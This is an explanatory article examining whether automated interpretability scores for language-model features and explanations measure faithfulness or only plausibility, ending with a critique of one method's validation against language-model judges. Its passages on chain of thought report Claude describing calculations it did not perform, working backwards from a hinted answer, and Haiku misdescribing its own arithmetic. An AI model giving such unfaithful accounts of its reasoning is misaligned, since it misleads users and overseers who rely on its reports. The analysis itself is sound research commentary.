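# Do automated interpretability scores that agree with language-model ratings measure faithfulness?

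## Faithful explanations, plausible explanations and what a score should show

Automated interpretability uses language models to explain what goes on inside other language models. A modern model has too many internal parts for people to examine by hand, so researchers have one model write the explanations and then score them automatically. To defend a scoring method, they often show that its scores agree with ratings from people or from other language models. This agreement supports the method only to the extent that the ratings reflect what the explained model does, and they can fail to reflect it even in ordinary cases.

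In one such case, described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, for 36 + 59. It answered 95. When asked how, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and every step in it is correct. But the researchers had also traced the computation inside the model and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95.

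Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, suggests why the model's explanation of its arithmetic differs from how it does the arithmetic. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it has to learn to do arithmetic without such hints.

The tracing has weaknesses, because the researchers worked through a more readable stand-in that reproduces the original model imperfectly, and they got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But they also checked the last-digit path in the original model, on a different task. The same internal parts are active when Haiku completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year works out as 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the parts that handle 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed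 to 1998, as expected if the model looks up last digits. The explanation that the model carries the 1 is therefore probably false.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes or what causes its output. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is true of the model. Haiku's explanation of how it did the sum is highly plausible but, on the evidence, unfaithful.

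Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made the best-known case for distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. They credit the distinction to Herman (2017) and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), and complain that many papers blur it or never name the property they are evaluating. To illustrate the harm, they describe a criminal court judge who sees a model's prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with no explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing even when the model's prediction is wrong.

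Reading an explanation carefully does not settle whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Everyone else relies on a sense of how the task should be done, so their ratings measure plausibility. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject comparison with human-written "correct" answers, as a faithful explanation should look bad when the model's reasoning is bad.

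The argument applies to readers who have only the explanation, the question and the answer. Lindsey and colleagues could reject the story about carrying because they had looked inside the model. A language model that grades explanations by reading them has the same limitation as a human reader, unless someone also gives it evidence from inside the explained model.

The usefulness of an explanation doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of the question. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers that came with sensible-looking highlights, and they would make better decisions even though every explanation was false.

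They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will always differ from the model on some input. They ask for a measure of degree that shows whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or range of inputs. A faithfulness score is an attempt at such a measure.

### Features, explainers, scorers and judges

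A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every internal unit of the model has a numerical value called its activation. The simplest unit is a neuron, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. Many researchers therefore work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after converting it into an internal code. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the code has room for very many units, but training penalises the network for using many of them at once. The SAE learns a dictionary and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of its entries. A feature is any internal unit or direction that researchers set out to explain, whether a neuron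 or one unit of an SAE. Šekrst and Geld point out that training rewards only accurate reconstruction. Nothing in it makes the features readable, so they have to be named afterwards.

Automated naming of features goes back to OpenAI's 2023 project *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a cheaper version for SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They recorded where each feature was active across 10 million tokens of text, then showed 40 short excerpts, with the active tokens marked, to a language model called the explainer. One feature was active in phrases such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer described it as prepositions and verbs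 of directional movement, often with the sense of a return.

A second language model, the scorer, then uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active in other excerpts. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the score. A judge instead reads an explanation and rates its quality directly. This difference matters for validation because only the scorer's predictions can be checked against recorded activations.

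### Three things an explanation may be about

An explanation of what makes a feature active is a prediction about which text will activate it. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) take the prediction to be that the neuron is active on every string that fits the description and on no others. Either kind of exception counts against the explanation. GPT-4 had described one neuron in a larger version of GPT-2 as "days of the week". Huang and colleagues found that the neuron stayed inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence and became active in another sentence, about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

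Even a description of when a neuron is active that holds without exception doesn't explain what the activity does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops could be helping the model capitalise the next word or count sentences. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite case in Google's Gemma 2 9B, where one feature pushes the model towards words about reputation, but no simple description covers the inputs that activate it.

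An explanation of one answer is a claim that a particular factor caused the model to give it. Many such explanations are attributions, which credit an output to parts of the input. A common way to calculate one is to delete each word in turn and measure how much the output changes. An attribution is false if the credited words make no difference to the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the two usual checks: removing the credited words should lower the model's confidence in its answer, and keeping only those words should preserve the answer. Both checks are imperfect because a text with missing words may be unlike anything the model normally receives, and the answer may change for that reason alone.

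Causal claims can also concern steps inside the model. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the obvious explanation is that it first identifies the state as Texas. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for Texas and activating those for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had still answered "Austin", that would have been strong evidence against the explanation. They also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so the explanation is true but incomplete. Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of degrees of faithfulness is useful for describing such cases.

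A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Treating it as an explanation means claiming that it reports the real reasons for the answer. That claim is false if the model never carried out a step it wrote down, or if something the text leaves out decided the answer. Anthropic found examples of both faithful and unfaithful reasoning in Claude. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features inside the model that represented the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could not find inside the model. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that would lead to the hinted answer. The cosine case is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the hint case, because Anthropic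 says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may have missed the calculation.

Haiku gave its explanation about carrying the 1 after its answer, so the explanation cannot have helped produce the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model computes the answer from both the question and the written steps. The steps can therefore influence the answer without recording everything else that influenced it. This complicates the usual test, in which researchers add a cue to the question and, if the answer changes, check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. As Sun notes, a chain of thought that omits the cue may be incomplete rather than false. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further and argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because a model's answer to a question and its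 explanation can both change from run to run.

### Encoded and used

The difference between a feature being active and a feature causing an answer is a case of a more general difference, between encoding information and using it. A model encodes information if someone can read it from the activations, and uses it if the information affects what the model does next. Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property from the activations.

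Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed in *Amnesic Probing* how far the two can diverge. They studied BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in hidden words. A probe could predict from BERT's activations whether a word began a phrase with about 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers then removed every direction in the activations from which a probe of this type could recover the property, and had BERT predict words again. BERT's word-prediction accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. When they removed detailed part-of-speech information in the same way, it fell from 94.1% to 12.3%.

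Part of that collapse comes from the number of directions removed, since removing as many random directions brought accuracy down to 56.5%. The phrase result is also slightly less clear when words are masked, as they are in BERT's training. In that case, removing the phrase information lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for random directions. It is therefore safer to conclude that BERT hardly uses phrase boundaries at this stage than that it ignores them.

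Newer models still show a gap between what a probe can read from their activations and what affects their outputs. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) breaks down a probe that reads truthfulness from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features. Over five runs, removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's own answer flipped 10.5% of its true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 5.9%, and removing random features flipped 1.0%. Removing larger sets of shared features flipped up to 27%. The difference between shared features and those that mattered mainly to the probe was smaller on held-out statements (12.2% against 8.5%), so the latter have some influence on the model's answers, but less than the shared features. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in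 Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3 14B, where a probe often recovers how concepts nest inside one another, but changing the relevant directions only weakly controls the model's predictions.

A probe can understate an internal state's role as well as overstate it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) identifies states in object-counting image models from which a probe recovers little about the count, even though altering them changes the model's answer.

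### From agreement to faithfulness

Suppose someone measures the air temperature with two thermometers on a sunlit wall. Through the day, their readings rise and fall together. Correlation measures how closely they do so, from 1 (perfectly in step) through 0 (no such relation) to −1 (perfectly opposed). Each thermometer also gives the same reading when checked again a moment later, which shows reliability, the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. But both read several degrees too high because the sun is heating the wall. They lack validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure. More readings from the wall would not reveal the error, but a thermometer in the shade would.

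Scores for explanations agree fairly well with human ratings. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 explanations on a four-point scale and compared the ratings with three scores (fuzzing, simulation and detection) that measure how well an explanation lets a scorer predict a feature's activity. The rank correlations, which compare only the order of the explanations, were 0.69, 0.60 and 0.59 respectively. But the raters compared explanations with excerpts of text, so their ratings are evidence about what makes a feature active, not about what the feature does to the model's output.

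Plausibility and faithfulness sometimes go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between GPT-4o's ratings of plausibility and a faithfulness score obtained by altering activations inside the model. The paper urges caution because the sample was small. If the relation held widely, ratings would be a usable stand-in for faithfulness, at least on average. However, for explanations that pair up spans of the input, Sun found that agreement with human annotations traded off against one standard measure of faithfulness.

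A score can also measure a real property of an explanation that falls short of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) measures faithfulness by how accurately a language model that has read an explanation predicts the explained model's behaviour in new situations. But those predictions can be correct even if the explanation contains only information that correlates with the behaviour, not its cause. Šekrst and Geld make a similar objection to natural language autoencoders, a recent method in which one model describes an activation in English and another reconstructs the activation from the description. They argue that a successful reconstruction proves that the text identifies the activation, but that the text can still misdescribe what the activation does. Their argument is conceptual, and there is some evidence against it. When the method's developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse"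 in a description of a planned rhyme and made the corresponding change inside the model, the model ended its line with "mouse" about half the time.

Sun observes that, because a model's reasoning leaves no directly observable record, it remains unclear whether current metrics measure faithfulness or something narrower. In Sun's experiments, training a model to do better on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness did not consistently improve its results on others, although we would expect it to if they all measured the same thing. A score's correlation with ratings is easy to calculate, but it shows that the score measures faithfulness only if the ratings themselves track what the model computes. Researchers are tempted to infer faithfulness from the correlation alone because ratings are much easier to obtain than a record of the model's reasoning.

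## How automated interpretability scores are calculated

Most scores for feature explanations follow the procedure OpenAI introduced in its GPT-2 project, which compares a scorer's predictions with recorded activations. Later versions keep this outline but change what the scorer predicts.

### From activations to an explanation

The first step is to run a large sample of text through the model and record each feature's activations. Paulo and colleagues found that about 15% of the features in their larger SAE for Gemma 2 9B were never active in the sample. Nobody can explain or score such a feature, so an average score covers only the features that the sample activates.

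The researchers then choose which excerpts to give the explainer. Many use those with the highest activations, and this choice affects the explanation. One feature in Gemma was most active on "buffer", but was also active on "buffs", "buffet" and "Buffy". When the explainer received only the strongest examples, it described buffers as things that separate or protect. That explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, two tests in which guessing scores about 0.5. When the explainer received examples from the feature's whole activation range, it added the colloquial uses and the television character, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. A wider sample can also make the explanation worse and lower its scores. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a clear explanation about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. The wider sample led to a vague one about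 prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54.

The explainer then writes its description. Paulo and colleagues give it 32-token excerpts, each with a list of the active tokens' activations. They expect such short excerpts to produce poor explanations of features that depend on longer text.

Finally, the scorer makes predictions for new excerpts without seeing their recorded activations, and a program compares the predictions with those activations.

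### Simulation

In OpenAI's original method, the scorer simulates the neuron by predicting its activation on every token of an excerpt, on a scale such as 0 to 10. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations *a* and the predictions *p*:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages over all tokens. Suppose a feature is active on the third and sixth of eight tokens, as in the first row below, and the scorer makes the prediction in the second row. Both rows average 1.75. The numerator is 57.5 and the denominator is √(75.5 × 53.5), or about 63.6, so r is about 0.90.

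| | Values on the eight tokens | r |
|---|---|---|
| True activations | 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 | |
| Prediction | 0, 2, 8, 0, 0, 3, 0, 1 | 0.90 |
| Every prediction doubled | 0, 4, 16, 0, 0, 6, 0, 2 | 0.90 |
| Second active token missed | 0, 2, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.70 |
| Active or inactive only | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.99 |

Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged because correlation ignores scale. A simulation score therefore measures whether the scorer predicted the right pattern of activations, not their absolute sizes. In the last row, a prediction that only separates active tokens from inactive ones beats the more detailed prediction in the second row. Paulo and colleagues argue that this holds for SAE features in general. These features are inactive on almost all text, so most of the variation is between active and inactive tokens, and a scorer can capture most of it without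 predicting differences in strength among active tokens.

The score also depends on the choice of excerpts. Researchers usually calculate the correlation on a mix of random excerpts and those that activate the feature most. Paulo and colleagues note that this biases the score, and that people accept the bias because simulating hundreds of excerpts per feature would be expensive. The scale can also hide differences between activations. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that OpenAI's method divides activations into equal bins up to the feature's maximum. If one outlier token has an activation of 100 and there are ten bins, activations of 12 and 19 fall into the same bin, so the score doesn't measure whether the explanation distinguishes them.

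OpenAI found that about one in 300 of GPT-2's neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took such a score to mean that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour on the text that activates it most. This is fair, because an r of 0.8 means that the predictions, suitably rescaled, account for 64% of the variance in the activations tested. But OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation and could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

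A simulation score is evidence about what makes a feature active. It is not a test of whether the feature affects the model's output, because calculating it doesn't involve changing activations and measuring the effect. OpenAI experimented separately with ablation scoring, which does involve switching neurons off.

A score called "simulation" may not be based on predictions for each token. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) define simulation as prediction for each token, but in the prompt they print, they ask the scorer for one number per text. A correlation across whole texts would not show whether an explanation picks out the right tokens. Validating a simulation score should therefore include reading the prompt as well as the definition.

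### Detection

Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to handle every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each with Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized open model, costs $3,600 or $18,700 by simulation, depending on the method, and $588 by detection. Detection also follows from their view that an explanation should separate text that activates a feature from text that does not.

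In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five excerpts with no tokens marked. It labels each excerpt 1 if it predicts that the excerpt activates the feature, and 0 otherwise. In one example from the instructions, the explanation is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", and the correct label is 1 for an excerpt about the Patriots' tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. To compare ways of writing explanations, Paulo and colleagues tested each feature on 100 excerpts that activate it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that do not.

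With equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, the plain share of right answers is a sensible score. When the numbers differ, balanced accuracy is safer:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (active excerpts identified ÷ all active excerpts + inactive excerpts rejected ÷ all inactive excerpts)

The first fraction is called recall. Precision is the share of excerpts marked active that really are active. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo works, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad, so it has high recall but low precision. The explanation "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't", which gives it high precision but low recall.

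Suppose there are ten active excerpts, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and ten inactive ones, five of which contain "stop" in another phrase. A scorer that applies the broad explanation exactly identifies all ten active excerpts but rejects only five of the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. If it applies the narrow explanation exactly, it identifies six active excerpts and rejects all ten inactive ones, for 0.80. The correct explanation scores 1.00. If the inactive excerpts were random text, however, hardly any would contain "stop", and the broad explanation would also score close to 1.00.

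Some researchers, including van der Ben and colleagues, report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen active excerpt receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half. When the scorer answers only 0 or 1, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy.

A widely used version of detection comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for comparing SAEs. They sample 1,000 features from each SAE, leaving out any that are never active, and have GPT-4o mini write the explanations and make the predictions. The test set for each feature has 14 sequences in random order:

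- 10 random sequences
- 2 sequences with the highest activations
- 2 importance-weighted sequences, which a program samples so that stronger activations are more likely to appear

The score is the accuracy of a model's predictions. Karvonen and colleagues call this model a judge, but it is a scorer because it predicts activations and does not rate the explanation.

Plain accuracy can mislead with this mixture. If none of the random sequences activates the feature, a scorer that always answers "inactive" is right on 10 of 14 sequences, or 71%, although its balanced accuracy is only 50%. A reader who takes 50% as the chance level for a SAEBench score will therefore overrate a score in the low 70s. Scores for single features are also noisy, because one mistake among the four active sequences lowers recall by 25 percentage points. Averages over 1,000 features are much steadier.

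### Fuzzing

A scorer can succeed at detection by recognising the right sort of text without knowing which token matters, so fuzzing tests specific tokens. The scorer reads the explanation and five excerpts with some tokens marked. For each excerpt, it answers 1 only if every marked token fits the explanation. In the football example, an excerpt with "tight end" marked should get a 1, while one with "about" marked should not. The score is again the accuracy or the AUC.

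Paulo and colleagues calculated several scores for the same 800 explanations. The rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. They expected this difference because the features are so rarely active that simulation mostly depends on picking the right tokens. They also tried two scores that need less computation. Embedding scoring turns the explanation and the excerpts into vectors and checks whether the explanation lies closer to the active excerpts. Surprisal scoring checks whether the explanation makes active excerpts easier for a language model to predict. The correlation with simulation was 0.28 for embedding scoring and 0.15 for surprisal scoring.

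Individual features show why the scores disagree. One explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise "is" as a likely token when it was marked, but such verbs occur in so much text that the explanation was useless for identifying which excerpts activated the feature. Another, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily accept a marked web address but couldn't tell which parts of it would activate the feature. For these reasons, Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

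Neither detection nor fuzzing tests whether an explanation predicts how strongly a feature is active. Zhang and Wang test this with a ranking task. The scorer reads the explanation and ranks three excerpts that have low, medium and high activation. The score is the share of questions with all three in the right place, and guessing gives one in six. To check the method, they made 80 artificial features and wrote a false explanation for each, which swapped the medium and high cases but was right about when the feature was active at all. The correct explanation scored higher than the false one for all 80 features on the ranking test, for 67 on prediction of binned activations, and for at most 22 on yes-or-no tests. Zhang and Wang built the artificial features to expose the weakness of tests that ignore activation strength, so the result does not show how often that weakness matters in real models.

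Like simulation, all these tests concern what makes a feature active. Huang and colleagues would call them observational, as opposed to tests that intervene on the neuron. They can undervalue a feature that has a clear effect on the output. For example, the feature that pushes Gemma towards words about reputation has a detection score of only 0.60.

### Purity

Detection treats the feature's activations as the ground truth and tests a language model's predictions against them. Purity, a metric from *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), does the reverse. A language model reads the explanation and a set of ordinary text sequences, without seeing the activations, and rates how clearly each sequence expresses the concept (0 for not at all, 1 for partly, 2 for clearly). *FADE* discards the sequences rated 1, treats the remaining ratings as the ground truth, and measures how well the feature's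 activations pick out the sequences rated 2.

To calculate this, a program sorts the sequences from the highest activation to the lowest and works down the list. At each position *j* it finds the recall R, the share of all concept sequences reached so far, and the precision P, the share of sequences reached so far that express the concept. Purity is the average precision:

AP = Σ (Rⱼ − Rⱼ₋₁) × Pⱼ

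Only positions that hold a concept sequence contribute to purity, because recall does not change at the others. Suppose five sequences remain, and the first and third express the concept. At the first position, recall rises from 0 to 0.5 and precision is 1. At the third, recall rises from 0.5 to 1 and precision is 2/3. Purity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. If the concept sequences came first and second, purity would be 1.

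Purity falls when unrelated text also activates the feature strongly, which is typical of features that respond to several different things. Its chance level depends on the test set, because ranking the sequences at random gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of them that express the concept. A purity of 0.5 can therefore be poor in one test set and good in another.

A high simulation score does not guarantee high purity. Puri and colleagues tested earlier explanations of Llama 3.1 8B neurons, written by an explainer trained to do well on simulation. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores had lower average purity than the full sample. Puri and colleagues' own explanations, written from the strongest examples with a different prompt, had much higher purity.

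Purity tests more strictly than simulation whether anything else activates a feature, but it addresses the same kind of claim and doesn't test causation. It also depends on the language model's ratings of the text, so errors in how the model interprets the explanation will make both the ratings and the purity score wrong.

### Intruder detection

All the scores described so far depend both on whether the feature responds to something recognisable and on whether the explainer described it well. A low score could therefore come from an unclear feature or a poor explanation. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) test features without using an explanation. The language model reads five excerpts, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the one that doesn't.

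The four active excerpts come from the same tenth of the feature's range, so that differences in strength do not give the answer away. The intruder activates other features but not this one. Markers surround the active tokens in the four excerpts and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder, in about the same number. The score is the share of intruders found, averaged over the ten parts of the range:

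intruder score = intruders found ÷ questions asked

Guessing gives 0.20. People can do the same task, and their scores for each feature closely track those of a language model.

Intruder detection does not use an explanation, so it does not test any of the three kinds of claim about what an explanation describes. It does not test causation either. A high score shows that the excerpts share something a reader can recognise. This suggests that a good explanation may exist, but it cannot show that a particular explanation is right, because attaching a false explanation to a clear feature would not change the score.

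### Direct ratings by a judge

Scores in the second family are judges' ratings, usually averaged. What a rating can show depends on what the judge sees besides the explanation.

Paulo and Belrose describe one such method, from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which a language model rates how relevant an explanation is to an excerpt and its activations. Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings that followed a similar scheme. The lowest of the four ratings meant that the explanation was unrelated to the text, and the highest meant that it described the activation of the tokens. The raters saw at least five excerpts for each feature, and the feature's rating was the average.

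Such ratings address what makes a feature active, and the judge has real evidence for them, but that evidence is one-sided if every excerpt activates the feature. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that ratings against a neuron's strongest examples measure only recall. They do not show whether the explanation fits weaker activations, or whether other text that matches the explanation would activate the neuron. For example, a judge who sees only "don't stop" and "won't stop" has no reason to mark down the explanation "the word *stop*", because it fits both excerpts.

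Other judges see only a question, an answer, and either an explanation of the answer or a chain of thought. Their ratings concern what caused the answer or the reasoning behind it, but they measure plausibility, even if the instructions ask for faithfulness. Neither kind of rating tests causation unless someone intervenes on the model and shows the judge the result.

### Composite scores

The third family adds several scores together. With components s₁ to sₖ and weights w₁ to wₖ that sum to 1, the composite is

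S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

The choice of weights in a combined score can alone determine which explanation ranks higher. Suppose one explanation scores 0.9 on detection and 0.1 on a causal test, and another scores 0.5 on both. With equal weights, they tie at 0.50. With weights of 0.7 on detection and 0.3 on the causal test, the first explanation ranks higher, by 0.66 to 0.50. If those weights are swapped, it ranks lower, by 0.34 to 0.50.

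Combining scores is also difficult because the tests use different scales. Guessing gives about 0 on simulation, 0.5 on balanced detection and 0.2 on intruder detection, so a score of 0.5 can be chance level on one test and a respectable result on another. Tests whose scores vary widely between explanations also influence the combined ranking out of proportion to their weights. Rescaling can reduce these problems, but someone still has to choose the weights. Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the tests in SAEBench because the tests differ in scale and noise, users have different priorities, and any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs.

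Puri and colleagues also report their scores separately. Besides purity, they calculate responsiveness, which measures whether sequences that express the concept have higher activations than those that do not, and clarity, which makes the same comparison using concept text that a language model writes from the explanation. For both, they pair every concept text with every non-concept text and find the share *q* of pairs in which the concept text has the higher activation. The score is |2q − 1|, so it is 0 when neither group tends to have higher activations and 1 when the activations separate the groups completely. Because of the absolute value, a feature that is always less active on concept texts also scores 1.

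Reporting the scores separately helps show what is wrong with an explanation. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low because a model that writes sentences about belts rarely produces the idiom. An average of the three scores would have been middling and would not have shown what to fix.

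Their fourth score, which they call faithfulness, does test causation, by changing the feature's activation and checking whether the model writes more about the concept. A composite score tests causation only if it includes a component like this. Even then, if the causal component has a quarter of the weight, an explanation that scores zero on it can still get a total of 0.75.

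## A faithfulness score that agreed with five language-model judges

Distributional Semantics Tracing (DST) is a method for explaining why a language model gives a wrong answer. Bhatia and colleagues, who published the first version in October 2025, evaluated it with a composite score they call faithfulness. To validate the score, they compared it with ratings from five language-model judges and found a correlation of 0.92. This section examines the case closely because the correlation is so high and because they published enough detail for others to check their reasoning.

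Many of their test questions follow a benchmark from *Racing Thoughts* by Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in which a short cue determines the right answer. For example, the model is given "I am in a forest. I see a trunk" and asked whether the trunk is an automobile part. It answers "Yes". DST bases its explanation on the concepts that are strongest inside the model as it processes the question. Its explanation here is that the model did not use the forest cue and defaulted to the car-related meaning of "trunk".

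### The score and the evidence for it

The score gives equal weight to two components:

F = 0.5E + 0.5A

E, the strength of evidence, is the gradient saliency of the words that the explanation cites, meaning how much the output would change if the model's internal representation of those words changed slightly. A, agreement with the truth, is either 1 or 0. Bhatia and colleagues give an example of an explanation that scores 0 on A, which claims that the model identified the trunk correctly. In the validation, F is on a scale from 0 to 10, like the judges' ratings.

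The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and a large Qwen3 model. They rated the faithfulness of 100 explanations. Bhatia and colleagues offer four pieces of evidence:

- The judges agreed with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85.
- Their average ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.9245 with the score.
- DST's explanations had a correlation of 0.8942 with the explained model's own chain of thought.
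- The score fell when the researchers deliberately damaged a good explanation.

From this they conclude that the score is a "valid and reliable instrument for measuring explanation faithfulness".

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between several raters beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed share of agreeing pairs of ratings, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0.85 is high but hard to interpret. The formula treats ratings as unordered categories, so it counts a 9 and a 10 as the same disagreement as a 0 and a 10. One explanation has an average rating of 9.55, which five whole numbers cannot produce, so the judges probably gave fractional ratings that someone grouped into categories. Bhatia and colleagues do not report these categories, and broad categories usually make agreement easier. Even a high kappa is only evidence that the ratings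 are reliable, which does not make them valid.

### How precise the correlation is

A sample of 100 may sound small, but sampling error is not the problem. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation is to convert it to a quantity that is roughly normally distributed:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For r = 0.9245, z is 1.619. Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√97 ≈ 0.102. The 95% interval for z is therefore 1.619 ± 0.199, which converts back to a correlation between 0.89 and 0.95.

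This calculation assumes the explanations are independent, which they may not be if many concern near-identical questions. Even if they carried only as much information as 20 independent explanations, the interval would be 0.82 to 0.97.

### A rubric that repeats the score

The judges received the prompt, the model's answer and the explanation, and sometimes the model's chain of thought. They did not receive gradients, activations or the results of any intervention. Yet Bhatia and colleagues asked them to check whether the explanation cites the words that most influenced the output, and told them that faithfulness means being true to the internal process, not sounding plausible. This distinction is right, but the judges could not apply it without evidence about the internal process.

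The rubric also overlaps with the score. It has three criteria: strength of evidence, agreement with truth, and relevance to verbalisation, which means consistency with the chain of thought. The first two have the same names as the components of F, and Bhatia and colleagues gloss influence as "saliency" in the rubric. They were in effect asking the judges to estimate E and A. The correlation suggests that the judges estimated at least one of them well. It doesn't support the choice of E and A as measures of faithfulness, because the researchers built that choice into both the score and the rubric.

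Suppose an explanation cites the right words and correctly describes the error, but the steps it gives from one to the other are made up. F does not test those steps, and the judges cannot see the actual ones, so the explanation could score high on both F and the judges' ratings.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a similar problem, called circularity, in the evaluation of search systems. A system that shares heuristics with the language model evaluating it can get better results without benefiting users. The paper recommends involving human annotators as a safeguard, but this would help less here, because people who followed the same rubric with the same information would be estimating the same two components.

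The judges also had a worked example, which contained the forest question, an explanation that the model had ignored the forest, and an ideal rating of 10. The same question is among the published examples from the validation, where its explanation received the 9.55. One repeated question out of 100 would barely affect the correlation, but the example also showed the judges that a perfect explanation has the form "the model ignored the context and defaulted to another meaning", which fits many questions in the benchmark.

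### What half of the score could achieve alone

E is the only part of F that depends on measurements inside the model. Someone who knows the correct answer can probably determine A from the text alone, at least for claims like the one that the model got the trunk right. So it matters whether the correlation with the judges comes from E or from A.

A could produce nearly all of it. Suppose that half of the explanations have A = 1, and that E varies independently of A with a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose also that the judges ignore E completely, and give a 9 to every explanation with A = 1 and a 2 to every other. The correlation between their ratings and F would be

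r = SD(A) / √[Var(A) + Var(E)] = 0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.93

This is slightly higher than the correlation Bhatia and colleagues found. The numbers are invented, and the real judges did not use only two ratings, but the example shows that a correlation of 0.92 can occur even if the judges' ratings contain no information about saliency. A better test would correlate ratings with E among explanations that have the same value of A.

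### Human judgments

In the main text of the first version, Bhatia and colleagues refer to agreement with human judgments. According to the appendix, however, the ratings behind the correlation came from the five models, which the researchers had prompted to act as expert human annotators. They also mention a small, informal study with people and report that its results agreed with both the models' ratings and the score. They do not report how many people took part or calculate a separate correlation.

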